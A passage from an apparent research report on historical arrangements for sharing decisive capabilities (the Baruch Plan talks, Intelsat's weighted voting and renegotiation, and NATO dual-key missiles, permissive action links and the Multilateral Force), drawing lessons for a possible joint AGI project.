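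| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority takes control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Ban on atomic weapons |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Information | By category, as each stage needs it | Much the same, with most of it after ratification | Exchange through a UN committee |
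| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | None specified; a violation warns other states | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Does not apply to punishment | Applies to all atomic matters |

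Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for secret Soviet work, which was the danger Bush and Acheson had tried to avoid. But the United States would also have kept much of its lead, because its engineers would still have known how to build a bomb and it would still have had plants that could make the material. If the convention had failed, the United States could probably have rearmed first.

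### From the first speeches to the Soviet bomb

Neither government moved far from its opening position. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. The same month Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. In October Baruch asked publicly why America alone should disarm as a gesture of goodwill.

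The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. The historian David Holloway examined cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. He suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The concession was limited, since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, and the cables suggest Molotov made it mainly to answer criticism.

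Baruch submitted his text for the Commission's report on 5 December, and Gromyko sent it to Moscow. At the end of the month, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Despite this majority, the plan could not go ahead because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report.

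Disarmament was hard to separate from control in the talks that followed. A Soviet amendment called for destroying finished and unfinished weapons. The Commission's majority wanted to dispose of them, which meant dismantling the bombs and using their nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The American delegate argued that the fuel was the real danger, so the important question was who would control it. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control apart from destruction.

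In June 1947 Gromyko presented more detailed Soviet proposals for control, which Time dismissed as "cut from old cloth". The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country, and its proposals contained almost nothing about secret plants.

Another Soviet amendment that year would have let the control agency decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu, drawing on the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, thinks the Americans missed an opportunity to ask which cases the Soviet Union meant, which could have moved the argument from the Security Council veto to the less sensitive question of the agency's powers. Instead, they held to their original terms. It is hard to say how much they lost, because nobody found out which cases the amendment covered.

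The Commission reported a stalemate in May 1948. In November 1948, a draft directive for the Soviet delegation still treated quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

The Soviet test surprised most American planners. Groves had usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The difference matters for staging because a government that expects to keep its lead for twenty years has much less reason to trade it away than one that expects to lose it in four.

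### Why the talks failed

Stalin's decision to build a bomb may by itself have been enough to defeat the plan. He launched a crash programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The cables show that he and Molotov followed the UN talks closely, but Holloway does not infer from this that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, which he could do by criticising the American plan and offering a coherent alternative.

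Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either. This is a participant's late recollection, but it fits the date of the crash programme. It does not settle whether Stalin would have refused every possible offer, because the United States never offered to disarm early.

Williams (2005) argues in *The Quick and the Dead* that Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept a plan that might preserve the American advantage even briefly. "Close" is too strong for 1946, when Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and their first bomb test was almost three years away. Stalin's commitment to the bomb programme is better evidence than its progress that he would not accept such a plan.

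Espionage worked against an agreement in two ways. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies reduced American support for international control, although historians disagree about how much it changed policy towards the Soviet Union. Spying also gave Moscow some of the information that the American schedule was meant to release slowly, which made the schedule less useful as a bargaining tool.

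Stalin's refusal to admit foreign missions would have obstructed any of the American proposals. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviet Union was cautiously interested in the consultants' plan but rejected Baruch's immediately. Baruch's terms made rejection easier. But the consultants had also wanted international staff to survey Soviet territory and run plants there, so dropping the clause on punishment would have left the main intrusion in place. Bechhoefer thought the quarrel over the veto let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", without arguing about the substance of control.

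The American bomb tests are a weaker explanation. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech, which probably made its promises to disarm less convincing. But the Soviet crash programme was already eleven months old by then. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as an example of rivalry among the American armed services.

There is more evidence of cynicism in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required substantial concessions. Williams quotes Baruch as believing that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". In August Truman signed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain.

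Some writers put more of the blame on the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Wu thinks the Americans relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from it. In 1948 Oppenheimer, who had helped write the consultants' plan, called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation for the failure. But he also asked why the United States had failed in something so important to it, and he criticised it for not approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

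Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have led to an agreement. They think success would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had equal conventional and nuclear forces.

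They caution that their study covers a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on the outcome. They also had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side, so American cynicism may look more important than it was because historians know more about it. Holloway's cables only partly fill the gap, since most date from the last three months of 1946, long after Stalin had decided to build the bomb.

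Even so, the failure of the talks after June 1946 seems overdetermined. By then Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and Truman would not give his up without controls that Stalin was unlikely to allow. The judgement is less secure for the autumn of 1945, when American policy was still changing from month to month. The causes were also connected, because the American monopoly gave Stalin a reason to want his own bomb, and growing distrust of the Soviet Union gave Washington a reason to keep its monopoly.

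### What staging can do when the lead is large

Staging can make it safe for a leading state to start giving up its advantage. The American schedule limited the first disclosures to material that government scientists already wanted to release, and the United States would have discovered a Soviet refusal to cooperate before giving up any plant or bomb. The schedule could not give the Soviet Union similar protection, because the Soviet Union would have given up almost everything it could bargain with in the first stage.

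An early halt to bomb production would have narrowed the difference. The United States would have kept its existing weapons as insurance, but the gap would have stopped growing. The consultants suggested keeping accounts at American plants, and these might have let others check the halt. But good accounts would also have revealed how few bombs there were, a secret so closely kept that Truman was shocked by it in 1947.

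The two countries could also have taken more steps at the same time. A State Department plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. If the United States had halted production while the survey continued, each side would have had something to lose by walking away. A shorter transition would also have reduced the time the Soviet Union spent without a programme of its own. But the survey was a major technical task, and rushing it would have left the United States less confident that the survey had found all the uranium.

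No schedule could have had the United States give up its advantage in equal steps. Going from seven bombs to six would have changed little, but giving up the last one would have ended its monopoly in weapons. The Americans would still have known how to make bombs, so the Soviet Union would have needed controls that could stop them from rearming. The United States, in turn, needed controls that could expose a secret Soviet programme.

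The Commission's majority also wanted the Commission itself to decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme first, then wait for the Commission to decide when the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union had little support in the Commission, where only Poland had joined it in abstaining.

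## How ownership shares and votes are set: Intelsat

In the atomic talks, the Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority votes. Partners can ease this problem by giving votes different weights and by choosing how many votes each kind of decision needs. The founders of Intelsat, the communications satellite network, did both. Their interim rules of 1964 gave the United States more than half the votes but required it to get some allies' support for important decisions. The founders also promised to negotiate new rules within a few years.

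### Why the United States shared a network it could have built alone

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched a communications satellite. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for talks in Rome that February, estimated that European countries would need several years at best to launch one on their own rockets, and many years to launch a competing system. Money was not an obstacle for COMSAT, the private company Congress had created in 1962 to set up a network with other countries. According to Forethought, COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, and it ordered the first satellite before any ally had signed an agreement.

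But the United States needed other countries' consent. Those countries had to build ground stations or let American firms build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. American officials also wanted the network to win goodwill in developing countries, which would be harder if Washington imposed it.

The likely alternative to a joint organisation was a private monopoly. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, planned to use satellites in medium orbits. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, because most of the traffic ran between the United States and Europe. Officials preferred synchronous satellites, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation and need simpler ground stations. A joint organisation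 gave them a way to push for that design.

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint AGI project, so it has a reason to stress how well sharing served American interests. But the position paper supports this part of Forethought's account, since it lists among the American objectives a single global system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership".

The Americans had considered renting channels to the Europeans, which would have been simpler and given the Americans the most control. It would also have made the Europeans customers with no share in the system. By early 1964 some European governments wanted to invest. They considered threatening to build a rival network but realised that they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a group for the best terms they could get.

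The members agreed to share costs that they estimated at $200 million. In return they received:

- part-ownership of the satellites, with a return on their capital from user charges
- satellite service, and the right to own their ground stations
- contracts roughly in proportion to their investment, where bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery
- free use of inventions and technical data from jointly funded contracts
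- votes on how to run the system

Members could use the technical data free of charge only for Intelsat's own equipment. The data covered satellites but not launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States kept the means of putting satellites into orbit.

### Who could pass or block a decision

Members set their initial quotas by estimating how much each would use the system, based on international telephone traffic. A member's quota determined its share of the costs and ownership, and its votes. This measure favoured the United States, the largest user of international telephony. The founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. When American officials explained the plan to a Soviet delegation in June 1964, the delegation objected to a majority that was based on telephone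 traffic and took little account of television.

The annex to the treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), lists the opening American share as 61.0%. Forethought gives 60.1%, which is probably a slip, since the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0%. The lower figure also conflicts with Forethought's statement that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. New members' combined original quotas could not exceed 17%, and existing members' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so a founder could lose up to 17% of its opening share. A share of 61.0% would have fallen to 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), but a share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

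A committee of the larger members, and of groups of smaller ones, governed the system. Its members were supposed to seek unanimity, and they usually achieved it. If they failed, there were three voting rules:

- Ordinary decisions, such as approving a particular ground station, needed a majority of the votes cast.
- Fourteen important kinds of decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 points, or 73.5 in all at the opening quotas. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges, the terms for new members and COMSAT's pay as manager.
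- If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, or 69.5 in all, for a few of these matters. They were the choice of satellite for basic global coverage, and the budgets, contracts and launches for the first two phases of the system.

The table applies these rules to the opening quotas and assumes that everyone outside the coalition votes against it.

| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decision | Important decision (73.5) | After 60 days, on some matters (69.5) |
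|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Britain | 69.4 | Passes | Fails | Fails by 0.1 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | Passes | Fails | Passes exactly |
| United States, France, West Germany | 73.2 | Passes | Fails by 0.3 | Passes |
| United States, Britain, France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

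The United States could therefore block anything, and it could pass ordinary decisions alone if the meeting had a quorum. The European members together held 30.5 points. If they voted as a group, they could block an important decision, because the United States could get only 8.5 points from other members. Those points belonged to Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on including in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. If all three sided with the United States, their votes were exactly enough to prevent the Europeans from delaying the first satellites for more than 60 days. The same 8.5 points were enough for a quorum, so the Europeans could not stop a meeting by staying away either.

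Growth in membership weakened the European position further, because the 17% cap protected the American majority but no rule protected the European veto. The margins stayed at 12.5 and 8.5 points while the founders' quotas shrank. If new members, all assumed to be non-European, held *n*% of the votes, the non-European members other than the United States would together have 8.5 × (1 − *n*/100) + *n* points. That sum reaches 12.5 when *n* is about 4.4, and beyond that point the United States could in principle pass important decisions without any European votes.

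### A share of votes is not a share of power

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a partner's vote makes a difference. A partner is critical to a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to pass a decision with that partner but not without it. Each partner's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all partners.

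Suppose four partners, A, B, C and D, have 55, 25, 15 and 5 votes. Under simple majority rule, A can pass anything alone and nothing can pass without it, so the other three have no voting power despite holding 45 votes.

If the threshold rises to 75, five coalitions can pass a decision: AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is critical to all five. B is critical to AB, ABC and ABD, while C and D are each critical only to ACD. The counts are 5, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 10.

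| Partner | Votes | Power under simple majority | Power with a threshold of 75 | Power under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 15% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| D | 5% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

With a threshold of 75, C has three times as many votes as D but no more power, because each can change the result only when the other votes in favor and B does not. When decisions must be unanimous, all members have equal power, which is one reason consensus appeals to small partners, including those in the space station.

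The same method shows what the 60-day rule did in Intelsat. If the founders are treated as three blocs, the United States had 61 votes, Europe had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. On ordinary decisions the United States had all the power. On important ones the United States and Europe needed each other, so each had 50% of the power and the third bloc had none. When the rule lowered the required margin to 8.5 votes, the United States needed only one of the other two blocs. Although no bloc's votes had changed, the United States' power rose to 60%, Europe's fell to 20%, and the third bloc's rose to 20%.

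The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although some partners almost always vote together. It also leaves out what partners can do outside the meeting, such as withholding money, leaving, or refusing to launch a satellite.

### The new rules of 1973

The interim agreement required a conference on permanent rules, which opened in Washington in February 1969. The chief American negotiator said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that American officials expected to finish quickly, but the talks took 27 months. By then Intelsat had dozens of members that had not helped write the interim rules, and they wanted a less American organisation. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970 that settled many disputes, and the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971.

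The United States made concessions on votes, management and competition. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), reproduced by the legal archive DIPublico, replaced the committee with a board of about twenty governors.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of votes | Estimated future use | Actual use |
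| American votes | 61% at first, at least 50.6% later | At most 40%, whatever its use |
| Passing a substantive decision | Majority, or the largest member's votes plus 12.5 or 8.5 points | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Can the United States block alone? | Yes | Only if at least three other governors also refuse |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT on contract for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
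| Separate civilian systems | Members committed to a single global system | Allowed after consultation |

The 40% cap limited the United States' votes but not its ownership share. Any votes above the cap went in equal parts to the other governors, which helped the smallest most. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, however many votes those three held. The United States had therefore given up an absolute veto as well as a majority.

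Competition from separate systems was harder to settle. Europe wanted to be able to launch regional satellites, and the United States had come to the talks opposed to any separate system. Under the compromise, a member planning a separate international system had to consult an assembly in which each state had one vote. The assembly would give a non-binding recommendation on whether the system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". Washburn recalled a long argument over whether to punish members that ignored these recommendations.

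The United States still had leverage outside the voting rules, because Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to COMSAT's president in January 1971, describes how Washington would use it. The United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite if two thirds of the assembly approved, but would make no advance commitment otherwise. U. Alexis Johnson saw only the "remotest possibility" of a two-thirds vote against American opposition. An advisory finding by the assembly could therefore stop a European project while Europe depended on American rockets.

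The clause eventually also helped the United States, which had argued hardest for a single system. In 1984 President Reagan permitted American companies to compete with Intelsat. The following year, Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead without being expelled even if the assembly found the companies' satellites harmful.

The Soviet Union was never a serious competitor to Intelsat. It set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic and Intersputnik stayed small. By 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat without being a member. Intelsat faced stronger competition from regional satellites and, from 1988, transatlantic fibre-optic cables. It had to charge all customers the same rates for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. With the Cold War over, the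 United States also had less reason to support cheap service for developing countries. Forethought names both pressures as causes of Intelsat's privatisation in 2001.

### Whether a promise to renegotiate is credible

The allies accepted American control in 1964 partly because they expected better terms later. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so delay seemed to favour Europe. The position paper had already stated that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, and that the Europeans might demand assurances about the final organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one.

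Members made only a weak written promise, to "seek to ensure" that permanent rules would take effect by 1 January 1970, and the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. If the talks failed, the United States would therefore keep its majority. A note in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that ratification required two thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two thirds of the quotas. Because the United States held more than half of the quotas, it could also stop the new agreement from taking effect.

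The United States nevertheless kept its promise, three years late. Washburn attributes this to COMSAT's managers, who saw membership growing and accepted that the organisation had to change. He was a negotiator recalling his own side's concessions, but his account fits the original reasons for sharing the network. If dozens of countries had left, the United States would have had a smaller market and lost much of the goodwill it had been trying to win.

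The United States also gave up its control slowly. It had tried to prolong the interim period, and COMSAT, an American company, stayed involved in management under contract until 1979, fifteen years after the first agreement. By 1973 Intelsat had chosen its type of satellite and achieved global coverage, so the members had made the decisions that mattered most to Washington before the new rules could change who governed the network.

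Whether a leader will keep such a promise depends mainly on how much it still needs its partners by then. Suppose the leader would lose 10 units by accepting new terms, and its partners will leave if it refuses. If it would lose 25 from their departure, it will renegotiate. If the technology has made it so strong that it would lose only 5, it will not. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, made harder because the project itself may cause the shift in power. Intelsat's members expected the leader's advantage to shrink. If the members of a project expect that advantage to grow, the followers should want their say at the start, when the leader still has a reason to make concessions in return for their cooperation.

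An expiry date would have strengthened the Intelsat promise. If the interim agreement had lapsed in 1970, the United States would have had to offer acceptable terms or lose the legal basis of the joint system. But an expiry date gives other members this leverage only if the leading country depends on the agreement. A country that physically holds a decisive capability could let the agreement lapse and keep the capability.

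### The part that governments kept out

Intelsat's members never faced that test, because its satellites gave nobody decisive power. In 1964 the US Defense Department wanted to share the commercial satellites, and some plans would have given the American military half the capacity. That March, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that European governments considered the idea a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria had reportedly said they could not join such a system.

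In Washington, Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on military operations, also objected. He wrote to President Johnson in May that sensitive military communications should not depend on a company that had to satisfy shareholders and foreign partners. He wanted the government to build its own system without further delay.

The permanent agreement exempted satellites used solely for national security, so it did not apply to the armed forces' separate networks. If the American military had relied on Intelsat's satellites instead, the 1964 rules would have given European governments a say in those satellites' budgets and launches.

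## Who can physically use the capability: shared keys and mixed crews

Intelsat's committee could vote to launch a satellite, but it needed someone with a rocket to agree to launch it. Allies that share nuclear weapons face the same gap between deciding and acting, so they have to settle who has the power to prevent a weapon's use and who has the separate power to cause it.

If a missile needs two keys and two governments hold one each, either government can prevent a launch, but neither can launch alone. This helps a government that fears its ally will drag it into a nuclear war, but not one that fears its ally will refuse to fire. Most nuclear sharing in NATO has given allies only the power to prevent a launch, and only for the weapons they helped to operate.

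The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto only in writing. A veto enforced by a physical key is harder to ignore, but its strength depends on who is present with the weapon.

### Two keys for one missile

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, each with a 1,500-mile range and a 1.44-megaton warhead. British crews operated the missiles and American officers had charge of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) traces this arrangement partly to domestic politics. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for how little it knew about American nuclear operations in Britain and how little control it had over them, so the government asked for a clause that would "at least appear" to give it some physical control over missiles on American bases.

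The agreement of February 1958 required the two governments to decide jointly whether to launch a Thor. It referred to NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, but the governments would decide based on the circumstances at the time, and neither had promised to turn its key.

Launch orders came through two chains of command, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command and the US Strategic Air Command. At the launch site, a British officer used one key to start the launch sequence, and an American officer used another to arm the warhead.

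Britain, whose crews held the missiles, had the more reliable veto. Only one American took part in the launch procedure, so Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have launched a Thor against British wishes. They are less sure that Britain could not have launched one without American consent. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault in all the missiles, but another launch officer recalled that looking for ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently with the aim of finding such faults. Twigge and Scott found no suggestion that any British crew considered an unauthorised launch.

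Early plans had included storing the warheads apart from the missiles as another safeguard. Planners estimated that a Thor would take 57 hours to get ready if the warheads were kept at an American base at Lakenheath, 24 hours if they were stored at the main missile bases, and 15 minutes if they were permanently fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so separate storage looked almost useless, and in May 1960 the decision was made to fit the warheads.

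A letter that month to the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, said this left the United States with no real control except one of the two firing keys. An ally with the other key, it said, could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

The keys also covered only the last step. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. British rules allowed this, and American officers in Britain would have noticed, but Twigge and Scott cite another historian's finding that no available record shows senior officials in Washington knew. One partner could therefore raise the alert level of a shared weapon alone. This was a serious gap because Washington was treating the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of Moscow's intentions.

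### What Congress found in 1960

American law let allies operate missiles and aircraft but required the United States to keep possession of the nuclear weapons until hostilities began. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy went to check whether the United States was keeping possession. In a later letter to the President, published by the National Security Archive, the group's leader, Chet Holifield, said they had visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey.

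Aircraft on alert were the clearest problem. Allied planes stood on runways with American bombs aboard, and the Defense Department had left the security of those bombs to the host country. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield recalled that the United States had technical custody of the weapons he saw but "very little real custody". He worried about spies, saboteurs, and seizure by an unstable government or in a colonels' revolt.

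A State Department summary of the committee's study, also published by the National Security Archive, lists six options for the future, ranging from complete American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies. Two in between would have shared possession with a multinational NATO force or transferred weapons to it. The committee mainly wanted Congress to debate the question openly and change the law if the practice was going to continue. The Eisenhower administration had resisted, arguing that a law permitting "joint possession" would limit American freedom of action.

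The official who wrote the summary thought many of the members had found what they hoped to find. A military review the following year, which President Kennedy had requested during the Berlin crisis, also found less cause for alarm. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, it judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, which was the committee's main worry. By September 1962 Holifield could report that security had greatly improved.

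### Locks with a distant key

During the 1960 tour Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. This became the permissive action link, a device in the weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters a code. The American veto had depended on an officer at the site with a physical key, but a code allowed it to depend on a headquarters hundreds of miles away.

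Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the advice of his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. For some bombs that were hard to refit, technicians would temporarily cover the arming plug's socket with a combination lock and keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents.

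Wiesner listed four things that a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty.

| Purpose of the lock | Wiesner's assessment in May 1962 |
|---|---|
| Stop a single deranged person | Partly achieved already; the new locks would probably be decisive |
| Satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside his review |
| Stop unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or battle | The new locks would certainly deter it |
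| Stop an organised group or foreign power from using a seized weapon | Not fully possible without a device that destroyed the weapon if someone tampered with it |

Project PAL had a budget request of about $23 million and a target date of August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest national priority.

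Holifield's committee had promoted the locks but thought Kennedy was applying them too widely. It wanted them on weapons that allies might seize, and thought that putting them on American ships would only cause delay and obstruction. General Lyman Lemnitzer, about to become NATO's supreme commander, agreed, because if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work. This was a practical concern, since Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

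Wiesner answered that commanders at any level could hold the codes. In an emergency, they could even give them to the American officer guarding the weapon. That would restore the old readiness but also some of the old danger, because anyone who captured the officer might get the code.

### The bombs in Europe today

The Thor missiles left Britain in 1963, and NATO now shares nuclear weapons through allied aircraft. The United States keeps B61 bombs in underground vaults at European air bases, where American personnel guard them. Governments do not publish the numbers, but analysts have for some years estimated that there are about 100 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve American F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission.

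NATO has said that a nuclear mission needs approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, in which most members sit, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Those rules bring more governments into the political decision than the two that supply the bomb and the aircraft, but physically using the bomb requires only the code and a willing crew.

### A fleet that no country would own

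The boldest attempt to share custody was the Multilateral Force, which American officials promoted in the early 1960s. By then, Soviet long-range missiles could reach American cities, and Europeans wondered whether the United States would still fight a nuclear war to defend Europe. The Wilson Center describes the project as one of Washington's efforts to make its promise to do so credible again.

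The plan for a multilateral force began in December 1960, when Herter suggested that the United States commit five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles to NATO, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*. Two years later, at Nassau, Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles for British submarines and proposed a mixed force for the other allies. Each partner would help crew and pay for the force and could veto the firing of its missiles, according to Time's *Multibafflement*. Washington then replaced the submarines with surface ships, just as the Europeans were becoming interested. The final design had 25 ships with eight Polaris missiles each, or 200 in all.

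The Multilateral Force was proposed alongside a more cautious plan, in which Britain and the United States would assign some of their own bombers and submarines to NATO. According to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (The Press, 1963), national crews would man these assigned forces, and either country could take its forces back if it believed its supreme national interests required this. The ships and missiles of the Multilateral Force would instead belong to NATO or a consortium of the contributing members.

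Mixed crews were meant to give the joint owners shared physical control of the missiles. A missile based in Turkey is surrounded by Turkish soldiers, whatever the agreement provides. On a ship at sea with a multinational crew, a government that wanted to take the missiles would control only some of the sailors. The design therefore guarded against seizure by a host country better than a key or a lock could, at least while the ship was away from port.

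The US Navy tested mixed crews on the destroyer USS *Claude V. Ricketts* for 18 months. Ten American officers and 164 American sailors served alongside men from other NATO countries, according to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*. In July 1965 the ship returned to Norfolk from five months in the Mediterranean with a crew of about 300 Americans, West Germans, Britons, Dutchmen, Greeks and Italians. In a news report preserved by Papers Past, its captain, Thomas Fortson, said he was more convinced than ever that mixed crews were militarily feasible.

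The trial is good evidence that sailors from six countries can run a warship together, but weak evidence about sharing nuclear weapons. The *Ricketts* was an American ship with an American captain, and it carried no Polaris missiles. Nobody aboard had to decide whether to obey a launch order that his own government opposed, or whether to stop shipmates from carrying out an order that only their government had given.

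### Four governments and one veto

The main difficulty with the Multilateral Force was that it offered Europeans a veto over launch, while those who doubted the American guarantee feared that the United States would not fire. The new fleet would still need American consent, and each additional partner with a veto could also refuse. If the United States gave up its veto, the force might reassure Europe more, but West Germany would then share the power to start a nuclear war without American agreement.

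West Germany's government was the fleet's strongest European supporter. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and a share in the fleet offered it a more equal place in the alliance. In talks in Washington in December 1964, Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, asked how much of the German interest came from a misunderstanding about whether the United States would drop its veto. According to the American record, published by the National Security Archive, Healey also argued that the exercise was most useful as education in nuclear strategy, and he doubted that this required mixed-crew ships. His American counterpart, Robert McNamara, replied that the problem was much bigger and that they had to consider the German public.

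Britain already had nuclear weapons, so the fleet would have added a large expense and little influence. The Labour government that took office in October 1964 preferred to stay out and, according to the Office of the Historian of the US State Department, opposed the force unless it was part of a larger integrated command. Prime Minister Harold Wilson proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, which would include British nuclear forces and be open to Germany and other allies. President Johnson told Wilson that his own overriding interest was making sure Germany took full part in some such force.

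France had its own bomb by 1960 and was building an independent force so that nobody else could veto its use. President de Gaulle rejected the Multilateral Force in January 1963. By late 1964 his government was attacking it more actively, because a German commitment to the fleet would tie West Germany more closely to the United States at France's expense.

The Soviet Union was concerned mainly that Germans would help own and operate nuclear missiles. Washington promised to keep a veto, but a later negotiation could remove it, while the training and the habit of sharing would remain. *North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Profileration 1964/1965* records that the Soviet Union attacked the plan at the disarmament conference in July 1964. The American delegate answered that the force would partly deter the Soviet missiles threatening Western cities and was compatible with stopping the spread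 of nuclear weapons.

That defence was strongest while the American veto lasted. Washington was in effect telling Moscow that Germany would gain no power to cause a launch, but some Germans hoped to gain that power eventually, and Washington could not satisfy both for long.

### Why it was dropped, and what the treaty closed off

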